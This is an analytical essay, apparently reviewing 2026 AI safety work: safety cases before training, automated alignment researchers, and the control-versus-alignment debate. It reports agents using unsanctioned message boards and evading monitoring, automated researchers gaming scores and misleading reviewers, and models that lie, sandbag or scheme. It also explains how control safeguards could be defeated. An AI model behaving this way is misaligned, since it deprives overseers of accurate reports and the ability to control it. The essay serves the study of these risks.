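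The less favourable reading is that alignment did not carry over to a stronger model. Three weeks after Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than Sol, OpenAI rejected the next version for being less honest and less willing to stay within its limits. This seems to me the more important lesson for the pace of alignment research, although a single regression is weak evidence of a trend. This reading is compatible with the tests having worked, since they revealed the regression. If alignment gains can disappear between versions, a good result for one model saves developers less work on the next than they might hope.

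### Safety cases before training

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because the complexity of new capabilities makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

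*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as normally supporting a decision to deploy a system. OpenAI wants the safety case made earlier because a model can do harm during training. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack.

An earlier argument is harder to base on alignment because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. The developer has to extrapolate from earlier versions and smaller runs, or show that the training environment would keep a misaligned model contained. OpenAI had already done something like this in August, when it held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. It restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

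The proposed guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several on alignment. Under these, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that try to exploit their environments. They should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, with thresholds that can block a run. Automatic graders should not see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

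IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models, which addresses Hubinger's worry that such a model could influence its successors. These rules give safety staff power inside the company, but the reviewers would all work for the developer that wants to train the model.

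OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, without live internet access, after a security overhaul. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A safety case that relied on monitoring before the review would have overstated how much of the agents' activity could be monitored.

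By 18 November, OpenAI had put part of the proposal into practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says it has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and holds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It says that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it depends heavily on security and isolation. These safeguards have to loosen once a model does practical work, and OpenAI says alignment then becomes more important. The evidence of alignment therefore has to be ready by the time internal use begins.

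OpenAI has since proposed shared checks that several companies would have to pass before building more capable models, according to an AI-assisted summary published on 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would measure how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would show that a model meets it. Pachocki thinks developers are heading towards models whose reasoning is too hard to monitor. The check could stop them from building such models, but it would not establish that a model is aligned.

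## Automated alignment research: letting AI systems do the remaining work

OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped in 2023 to hand most alignment research to an AI system, and Leike still does. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then work out how to align a superintelligence, if people could eventually have done so themselves. People would also be well placed to check it, because it would be working at a human level in their own field.

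Leike expects an automated alignment researcher to emerge from many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers improve their safeguards gradually too. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, whereas a year earlier people wrote most of it by hand. Claude could also do standard jobs such as fine-tuning and evaluating models mostly on its own, and it ran the automated audits. Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 had also passed the team's research brainstorming interview.

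In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 people with the tools can do the work of 100 without them, each person is a third more productive. The poll therefore implies a speed-up of about 1.1 to 1.3 times, which is useful but far from automating the research.

To go further, an AI researcher needs a way to tell whether its ideas work. Leike lists several areas where they could be scored. PGR measures progress in scalable oversight, weak-to-strong training and unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to use what it knows without human labels. Automated audits can score the alignment of commercial models, and automated attacks can score control measures. In other areas, researchers could write a scoring guide and refine it until models found it hard to exploit.

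Models may still lack research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. This is a fuzzy task, but Leike thinks developers could compensate by training models on examples of good taste, or by letting them try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and repeat those experiments several times. He adds that choosing which ideas to pursue takes up only a very small part of his team's time. These choices may matter more than the time spent on them suggests, since a badly chosen question can waste all the work that follows.

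### Tests of automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. That was a single trial with simple scoring, so it doesn't show that such methods fail on large models in general. Anthropic did conclude that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they are given.

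A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. In it, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with a user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when an adversarial prompt disguises it |
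| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
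| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the score with the four working alongside it. AI monitors read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

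Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of its gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Closing 50% of the gap on all three gives 50%, but closing 90% on two and none on the third gives zero. An agent therefore had to make progress on every benchmark to score well.

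According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better in Petri, an automated auditing tool. But when the agents worked with only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. People had chosen and checked the benchmarks, so they deserve part of the credit for the success.

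Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

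Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The agents saw their scores and could try again, but the human researchers could not revise an idea after submitting it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. However, the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

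In a second, more informative comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents seem to need little human guidance on problems with a good score to aim for. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. The agents were good at refining known ideas but not especially original, since 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique.

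The improvements may have made the models somewhat less capable. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged general capabilities, but its check could miss a drop of 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the reported methods as preserving general capability. The revised version says they "largely" preserve it and drops "Reliably" from the title.

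Monitors found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, some of which involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one cheating entry, a lucky resubmission, ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. The monitors caught these cases partly by reading the agents' reasoning, which may be less revealing in future models.

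The part of the study closest to Leike's plan had a weaker model align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's result is impressive, but the model was optimising the same kind of audit score that the researchers used for the comparison, whereas in the main experiments the audits were an independent test. Anthropic's own training also has to address problems beyond the ten in the study.

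Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Pachocki fears can erode a model's good character. They also warn that automated researchers have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. This is a serious gap for certification, because certifiers most need to rule out undiscovered failures.

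### Convincing research with undetected errors

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think the plan could fail even if the agents are honest (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, considers a series of AI agents, each of which helps show that the next is safe to deploy. At every step, the agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is scheming. The researchers fear that this assessment will be convincing but wrong.

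Their argument begins with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Two of these tasks are central to a safety assessment. Researchers can't test a powerful model in a dangerous situation, so they have to judge how much an honesty test or an experiment on a weaker model reveals about how the model would behave there. They also have to combine many such findings, which often depend on the same assumptions.

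A shared assumption can greatly weaken the combined evidence from many papers. Suppose the odds that a model is scheming start at even, and ten papers each halve them. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption and are worthless, the probability is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher, even if the papers contain no other mistakes.

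Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents' errors may be harder to spot. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots. Agents can also produce far more research than anyone has time to read, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

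Other sciences recover from bad judgment by trial and error. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment, the first sign that an assessment of a model was too optimistic could be a catastrophe caused by that model. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do well on these hard judgments the first time. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or use scalable oversight to break the judgments into simpler parts. But nobody can confirm that the skill carries over without a way to check the hard task, and existing oversight methods don't handle correlated evidence well. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to delegating the problem for a similar reason.

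The best reply to the critique is to give agents only work that can be scored and leave judgments to people. Chen and colleagues cite the critique as a reason for choosing failures that have benchmarks. Human researchers would still make mistakes, but they would have more and better experiments to base their decisions on. Anthropic expects the main bottleneck to shift from having ideas to evaluating them, and hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help train agents for work that is harder to score.

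This division is harder to maintain than it sounds. A reader commenting on Leike's essay pointed out that even a routine coding task involves dozens of judgments, such as what to plot and which patterns to report. Leike's proposal to repeat interesting experiments would catch lucky results, but not an error that every copy of the model makes. Reviewers could use models from several companies, though these learn from much of the same text. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which agents work on research projects that people have already finished, without seeing the outcomes, and their conclusions are compared with what people found. They also propose having one team plant errors in a body of research and a second team, with AI help, try to find them. Either test would measure how often this kind of research misleads people, which a safety assessment could take into account.

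### Repeated experiments and human understanding

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak rejects the argument that current alignment is good enough for an automated researcher to take over. He thinks the field needs ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and compliance with what people intend, including in large groups of agents, rather than one clever idea that an AI system might supply. He expects this to take many rounds of experiments, in which AI can help but "will not be a magic bullet". He also says developers shouldn't wait for AI to solve alignment, because in the meantime they will keep using AI for higher-stakes work, including research on more capable models.

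The August study is a partial reply, since its agents were best at repeated experiments. They scored about 150 methods per failure within two days. But each method needed only half an hour of training, and some failures may appear only when an agent has been working for days. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the last, 150 of them take almost three years, however quickly the researcher thinks. More computing power allows more experiments at once but doesn't shorten such a sequence. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast which experiments will succeed, so that researchers can skip many of the others. This doesn't affect Barak's point about waiting, which concerns how soon people start relying on the models.

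Leike's plan also assumes that people will understand what the automated researcher is doing. Bodkin and colleagues doubt that people will keep making the effort, even if they are able to. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research that models drive. They also examined open-source AI projects, where the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for contributions with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Reviewers are evidently giving each line less attention, though this doesn't prove that they understand less, and companies may work differently from open-source projects.

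Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether people still understand the work. Independent auditors with long-term access to a company would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it. They would then call in the people responsible at short notice for something like an oral examination lasting perhaps ninety minutes. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one of them would have to show that they had understood it when they approved the work.

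A failed audit would pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team fixed the problem. A team that failed repeatedly could lose its authority to release anything. Individual researchers would face no penalty, so that they have less temptation to cheat. If the people responsible for a company's research fail to understand a quarter of it, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. If the share is only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

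Nobody has tried the scheme at a frontier company, and its examiners could pass research that contains the errors Bowkis and colleagues fear. The scheme requires a deep understanding of an experiment's design and implementation, but only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. A team could explain perfectly how it ran an experiment and still misjudge what the result implies about a stronger model. Bodkin and colleagues reply to this kind of concern that the audits would be "an early warning and a safety brake", and would not make automated research safe by themselves. The audits make sense as a brake, since people who don't understand an experiment can't judge its implications. But they would also limit automated research to a pace that people can follow, which competing companies may be unwilling to accept.

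### Whether automation speeds up alignment enough

Even if automated alignment research works, it has to work fast enough. Suppose alignment needs a more years of work at today's speed, and dangerous capabilities are c years away. If AI multiplies the speed of alignment research by s and that of capability research by t, alignment comes first only if

a/s < c/t, which is the same as s/t > a/c.

If alignment needs ten years of research without any speed-up (a = 10) and capability needs two (c = 2), alignment finishes eight years late. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, alignment takes two years and capability takes about five months. Equal speed-ups shorten the delay but never change which finishes first. Alignment finishes first only if its speed-up is more than five times capability's.

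Nobody knows a, but there is some evidence about t. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests a value near 2. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord gets only 1.4 from the published test scores, because he attributes part of the jump to one unusually large training run. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has passed its own threshold of two years' progress in one. In the example, alignment research would have to move more than ten times as fast if t is 2, and more than seven times as fast if it is 1.4. The tools that Anthropic's managers valued in late 2025 gave a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.3. Agents have improved a lot since then, but there is no published estimate of s to compare with METR's figure for capabilities.

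Alignment may gain more from automation. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, because the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. A large supply of cheap AI researchers would relieve that shortage. Many alignment experiments also need little computing power, as the half-hour training runs in the August study show, whereas improving the most capable models takes a lot. But a method that works on small models still has to work on the largest ones, and the April method gave no clear benefit when Anthropic tried it at production scale.

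However, capability research usually has quicker and more reliable feedback, and Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly for this reason. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects weaker feedback to affect some alignment work much more than the rest. Designing and running experiments takes nearly the same skills as capability research, so AI should automate both at about the same time. Direct work on a particular model, such as checking its training data, could also use a lot of AI labour. Conceptual research, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, is harder to automate because there is no reliable sign of progress.

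Suppose two of the ten years of alignment work are conceptual. With t = 2, capability arrives in one year. Even if AI could do the other eight years' work instantly, people and AI together would have to do the conceptual part more than twice as fast as today to finish in time. Speeding up experiments further would not help. This is a good reason to concentrate human researchers on concepts and measures now, while agents take over more of the experiments.

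Developers also influence s through what they choose to automate. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that AI companies concentrate on benchmarks for capability research, and that the safety community should build more benchmarks for safety research so that models improve at it just as quickly. Better benchmarks would help with problems where progress can be scored numerically, such as resistance to jailbreaks. People would still have to decide which numbers matter and whether a technique will keep working on smarter models.

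The inequality treats s and t as constant, which makes alignment's prospects look better than they are if the best automated researchers arrive late. Suppose capability is one year away and alignment research goes at only twice today's speed for the first nine months, completing one and a half years' worth of work. The last three months then have to produce the other eight and a half years' worth, at 34 times today's speed. Meeting OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would not help much if the same system also sped up capability research from the day it arrived.

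Leike's strongest answer is to aim first for a smaller goal, a human-level AI researcher that can be trusted. If making such a model trustworthy takes only one and a half years of work at today's speed, and the model is two years away, the work will be done in time as long as AI speeds up alignment research as much as capabilities research. The developer would still have eight and a half years' worth of work to do before it could align a superintelligence. That work would also have to take less time than building the superintelligence, unless the developer used the new researcher mainly for alignment and put off building anything much more capable.

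## Control as a bridge: the argument from slow alignment progress and the objections

Leike's smaller goal is to build an AI researcher that people have good reason to trust, but a model may be able to do the research before people have good reason to trust it. Supporters of control think developers could still use the model to help with alignment research that is behind schedule, under safeguards that would hold even if it were scheming.

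Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* compares control with the way companies guard against disloyal staff. A company that takes security seriously makes sure that a disloyal employee can't do much damage, rather than trying to prove that every employee is loyal. On this approach, a scheming model causes a catastrophe only if alignment and control both fail.

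### The argument in four premises

The argument from slow alignment progress goes roughly as follows:

1. The first transformative models may be scheming.
2. Alignment research will probably be unable to rule this out before developers rely on those models.
3. Developers can find out sooner whether their safeguards would hold against a scheming model.
4. Models working under those safeguards can help to finish the alignment research.

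If all four are true, control should carry most of the load until alignment research catches up.

The first premise is only a claim about what is possible. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures from November, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising this sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks nobody can yet count on any proposed fix. But seeking a high score isn't scheming, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get past a scorer. FAR.AI's summary of an April conference on control, *ControlConf 2026* (2026), likewise attributes most of today's misbehaviour to causes other than scheming. The premise therefore depends more on what future training might produce, as in Hubinger's account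 of long-horizon tasks, than on any schemers found so far.

The second premise is about ruling out scheming, so it could be true even if Garriga-Alonso is right that current alignment methods will be enough.

Redwood supports the third premise by separating a model's goals from its abilities. To test control, a team of people plays the schemer and tries to defeat the safeguards using the model's abilities. The team has more time to think and more knowledge of the safeguards than the model has. It can also fail and try again, whereas a model that fails once may reveal that it is scheming. If the team can't defeat the safeguards, a schemer of similar ability probably can't either. The developer still has to make sure that the model isn't hiding abilities from the test.

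Redwood also counts catching a model in the act as a success. Control then only has to work until the first attempt is caught, because proof of serious misalignment would make a shutdown much more likely. This may be optimistic about how companies would respond. A commenter on Wentworth's critique of control recalled Redwood itself arguing that a company might keep using a model it had caught trying to do something very bad.

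The fourth premise is that control can serve as a bridge to aligned AI. A supporter of control described the plan in a discussion of Mark Xu's *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*. Developers would first use control until models are capable enough that they could replace the best human scientists if people could trust them. They would then use these models to build successors that are equally capable, trustworthy because they are aligned, and wise enough to take over decisions. Finally, the successors would work out how to align anything more powerful.

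### Why slow progress alone doesn't favour control

The first two premises say that alignment is late, which doesn't by itself make control the better investment. Let p be the probability that a model schemes, and q the probability that it causes a catastrophe if it does. The risk from scheming is then

risk = p × q.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a model being misaligned (p) is 0.2 and the probability of control failing if it is misaligned (q) is 0.5, which gives a risk of 0.1. Better alignment might halve p, or better control might halve q, and either would reduce the risk to 0.05. If the two improvements cost the same and arrived at the same time, a developer would have no reason to prefer either. Slow alignment progress favours control only if developers can lower q sooner than p, measure it better, and keep it low as models become more capable.

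The strongest argument for control is that q is easier to bound than p. Since p can't be greater than 1, the risk can't be greater than q. A developer who showed that q was at most 0.05 would know that the risk was at most 5%, even if every model schemed. Showing that p was at most 0.05 would give the same guarantee, but nobody knows how to do that for a model that can pass the tests.

Measurements of q also have large errors. Redwood estimates that if tests put q below 1%, the true figure is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the team may have missed an attack or misjudged what the model can do. With p = 0.2, the risk would then be 1% to 4%, while the test result implies less than 0.2%. Most of the remaining risk would come from mistakes in the evaluation, so stronger safeguards wouldn't help much unless the evaluation improved too.

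Redwood thinks controlling early transformative models requires no breakthroughs, so developers can probably lower q soon. But a low q in research won't protect a company that doesn't use the safeguards. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, claims that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI had not applied those methods adequately. The opening talk at ControlConf similarly suggested that the main constraint may be companies' willingness to give up some capability for safety.

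Keeping q low is the hardest condition to meet. Redwood expects its approach to fail once the most capable models are too far ahead of the people and weaker, trusted models that watch them. In the discussion of Xu's post, one supporter distinguished three levels of AI:

- systems about as smart as decent software engineers, which could speed up research tenfold
- systems that match or beat top human scientists at nearly everything
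- systems slightly smarter than any human

The supporter thought control would probably be breaking down by the third level. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, sees the central challenge as strategies that no human could have come up with. These would defeat both the safeguards and the evaluation, since a human team can't test for an attack it can't imagine. *AI as Normal Technology* gives a more hopeful forecast, that control will keep pace with capabilities if companies and governments invest enough. This is a cautious forecast about future research, and nobody has yet tested it on models beyond human ability.

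### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from April 2025, accepts the second premise but draws a different conclusion. Its author thinks researchers are unlikely to understand alignment adequately before developers start using early human-level systems, and even less likely to know that they have succeeded. But they may still be able to catch and fix misalignment. The name comes from the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

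A developer would train a model with existing methods and check it for misalignment in many ways, including interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If a check found warning signs, the developer would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once no warning signs remained, it would release the model and keep monitoring it. Anthropic had already done this on a small scale with Claude 3.7, when it found that partly trained versions cheated on programming tasks and partly removed the cheating by changing the training.

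Bumpers mainly lower p in the formula, since the developer throws out the models it catches. Control is meant to keep q low whatever the model is like. The two approaches share some work, such as monitoring, but bumpers make sense only if existing methods can produce an aligned model after a reasonable number of attempts, which the author thinks they probably can.

The author hopes that half a dozen largely independent checks would be enough, although none is reliable alone. If each of six checks misses half of all misaligned models, and the misses are independent, only one misaligned model in 64 gets past all six. Repeated attempts weaken this protection, as with OpenAI's plans after GPT-6.1 Astra. If every attempt produced a misaligned model, the chance that at least one of 20 would pass is 1 − (63/64)²⁰, or about 27%. The essay suggests that with excellent checks a developer might repeat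 the process thousands of times without much harm. Keeping the chance of a miss below 10% over even 1,000 such attempts would require each of the six checks to catch nearly four out of five misaligned models, still independently of the others.

The essay acknowledges that a developer using bumpers could no longer make highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and that its understanding would look more like today's machine learning than like aerospace engineering. The author also expects the approach to fail with substantially superhuman models, which might evade the checks in ways no human tester would think of. Like Redwood, the author hopes that early human-level systems will have done much of the remaining safety research by then.

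### Wentworth's objection that most of the danger comes later

Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that control addresses a small part of the problem, not that it will fail. In his simplified picture, AI passes through two important stages, an early transformative stage at roughly human level and then superintelligence. He considers 2–20% a sensible range for the chance that an early model schemes successfully, but believes most of the danger comes from superintelligence.

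The most typical disaster, in his view, starts when a company asks its early transformative AI how to align a superintelligence. Without scheming, the AI produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, and the company's alignment team has only worked on weaker models, so the company believes it has a solution and goes ahead. In one variant, the AI flatters the team by finding clever arguments for its favourite ideas. In another, researchers establish that the AI isn't scheming and wrongly take this as a sign that its solution will work. Control would prevent none of these failures. Bowkis and colleagues fear the same kind of convincing error.

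Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, called this a reasonable account of control's main limitations but didn't think it justified giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought stopping early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale was robustly good, and that the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to ignore the problem. Eight months later, Wentworth replied that they had found their point of disagreement but had not yet debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early models to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

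Another commenter illustrated Wentworth's view with numbers. Suppose the early stage carries a 10% risk, as in the example above, and the later stage a 99% risk. Spending a billion dollars on control would cut the early risk to 5%, and spending a billion on alignment would cut the later risk to 98%.

| Spending | Chance of surviving both stages |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9% |
| Control | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95% |
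| Alignment | 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8% |

The commenter concluded that both are well worth the money, but the model favours alignment, which adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival. Alignment also does better under a less pessimistic assumption than 99%. If the later risk were 50% and the same spending on alignment doubled the odds of surviving it, the overall chance of survival would rise from 45% to 60%, while control would raise it only to 47.5%. In this model, control matches alignment only if the early stage is as dangerous as the later one.

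However, the calculation leaves out the fourth premise. If research by controlled models also raised the chance of surviving the later stage from 1% to 2%, control would do slightly better than alignment, at 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%. Whether control deserves a large share of the effort therefore depends heavily on how much good alignment research controlled models would produce.

### What research controlled models could do

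Wei Dai, replying to Xu, doubted that controlled, misaligned models would produce much of the research that matters. He thinks some parts of alignment are philosophically confusing and hard to check. The models could help with the rest, but these parts would remain a bottleneck, and the models might persuade some people to trust work that didn't deserve it. Developers would then probably use the controlled models to control more powerful ones, and the arrangement would become more fragile with each step.

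Most control experiments don't address this worry. One critic points out that the safeguards in these experiments usually succeed if they catch the scheming model, even if it would have done no useful work. The reported usefulness is how much an aligned model could do under the same safeguards. A developer could therefore have a very low q and still get poor research from a model that deliberately holds back. Shlegeris regards getting useful research out of scheming models as part of control, but he replied to Wentworth that researchers had mostly studied how to prevent concentrated catastrophes, which is technically simpler.

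A supporter of control replied to Dai that a lot of helpful alignment work involves no deep conceptual problem, and that people might have to check only a small share of what the models produce. The aim would be to take models that outperform top human experts and align them well enough that people could hand difficult decisions over to them. With huge amounts of AI labour, developers could test their methods on many deliberately misaligned models, and check the results on conceptual questions whose answers people already know. He thought reaching about 95% confidence this way would be difficult but not impossible. He also admitted that 95% is objectively unreasonable for such a decision, though better than nothing. It also falls far short of what one would want from a certificate.

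This reply makes the fourth premise plausible for experiments but much less plausible for judgments about what they imply. The evidence on automated alignment researchers supports this distinction, since they have done best on problems where their work can be scored. Control doesn't remove that limit, and it has to allow for the possibility that the AI researcher is trying to mislead people.

Dai also argued that control makes AI more commercially useful, which would speed up the race between companies and make a pause harder. The supporter was very sceptical that more control research would have much of this effect. A commenter on Wentworth's post also objected that companies would use controlled models to build superintelligence just as readily as to align it. In that case control alone wouldn't help alignment finish first, because equal speed-ups don't change the order. Shlegeris replied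 that this objection would count against almost any plan without a pause, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan. Redwood also advises companies to delay building vastly superhuman systems for as long as weaker ones can solve the critical problems.

Some critics also worry that control could prevent the small disasters that would otherwise alert people to the danger. Shlegeris's side replies that this argument applies equally to alignment research, and that control can itself produce a warning by catching a model trying to cause harm. It would also be reckless to leave a model uncontrolled in the hope that its first serious attempt would be a small one.

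### How long control would remain useful

A 2026 post on the LessWrong forum compared the value of additional work on control and alignment by the range of capability over which each would make a difference. If the weakest model able to take over the world without special safeguards scores 200 in arbitrary units, basic control measures might raise that threshold to 225. Control would then help prevent a takeover only by models between those two scores, and each further improvement would have to hold back an even more capable model.

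The author argues that alignment researchers struggle with algorithms and data, which don't look for ways to defeat them. The difficulty of alignment should therefore rise more slowly with capability than the difficulty of control, and alignment methods should keep working for longer. The author also believes that training on human text gives models a fairly forgiving starting point, which only a large amount of reinforcement learning would erase. Pachocki's warning about further optimisation makes this less reassuring.

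The width of the range matters because models may pass through it quickly. If capability rises by g points a month, a range of w points lasts w/g months. At 5 points a month, the 25 points in the example would last five months. Leike's smaller goal might require one and a half years of alignment work at today's speed, so finishing it in five months would take research 3.6 times as fast. If capability grew half as fast, the range would last ten months and research would need to be 1.8 times as fast as today.

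The author estimates how many people already work in each area:

| People counted | All technical safety | Control | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At established organisations | about 750 | about 40 | about 180 |
| Including independent researchers, fellows and student groups | about 1,500 | about 100 | about 300 |

These rough guesses imply that the current ratio of alignment to control researchers is between 3:1 and 4.5:1. The author thinks an additional person achieves about four times as much in alignment as in control, and recommends a ratio of around 8:1. With 40 people on control, that would mean 320 on alignment, or 140 more than now. The author would take the extra people from other areas, such as interpretability, and doesn't consider it a serious mistake for the field to be off by a factor of two.

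Commenters preferred lower ratios. One suggested three or four to one, partly because AI companies already have commercial reasons to improve alignment in the near term. This commenter also thought developers could make it much harder for a model to start unmonitored copies of itself inside the company, which would keep control useful for longer. Another leaned towards two or three to one, because control also helps with imperfectly aligned models. If a model cheats on 10% of difficult tasks, control measures might reduce that to 2%. Either proposal would leave the field roughly as it is or move it somewhat towards control. Xu had gone further and guessed that the right split among his readers was about even.

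Another reply was that the useful range starts earlier than the post assumes. A model too weak to take over the world might still sabotage alignment research or hide its abilities, and the consequences could carry over to its successors. This seems right, and it considerably weakens the case for 8:1, because Shlegeris's main worry is sabotage and escape by early models, both of which could happen before a model can defeat humanity on its own.

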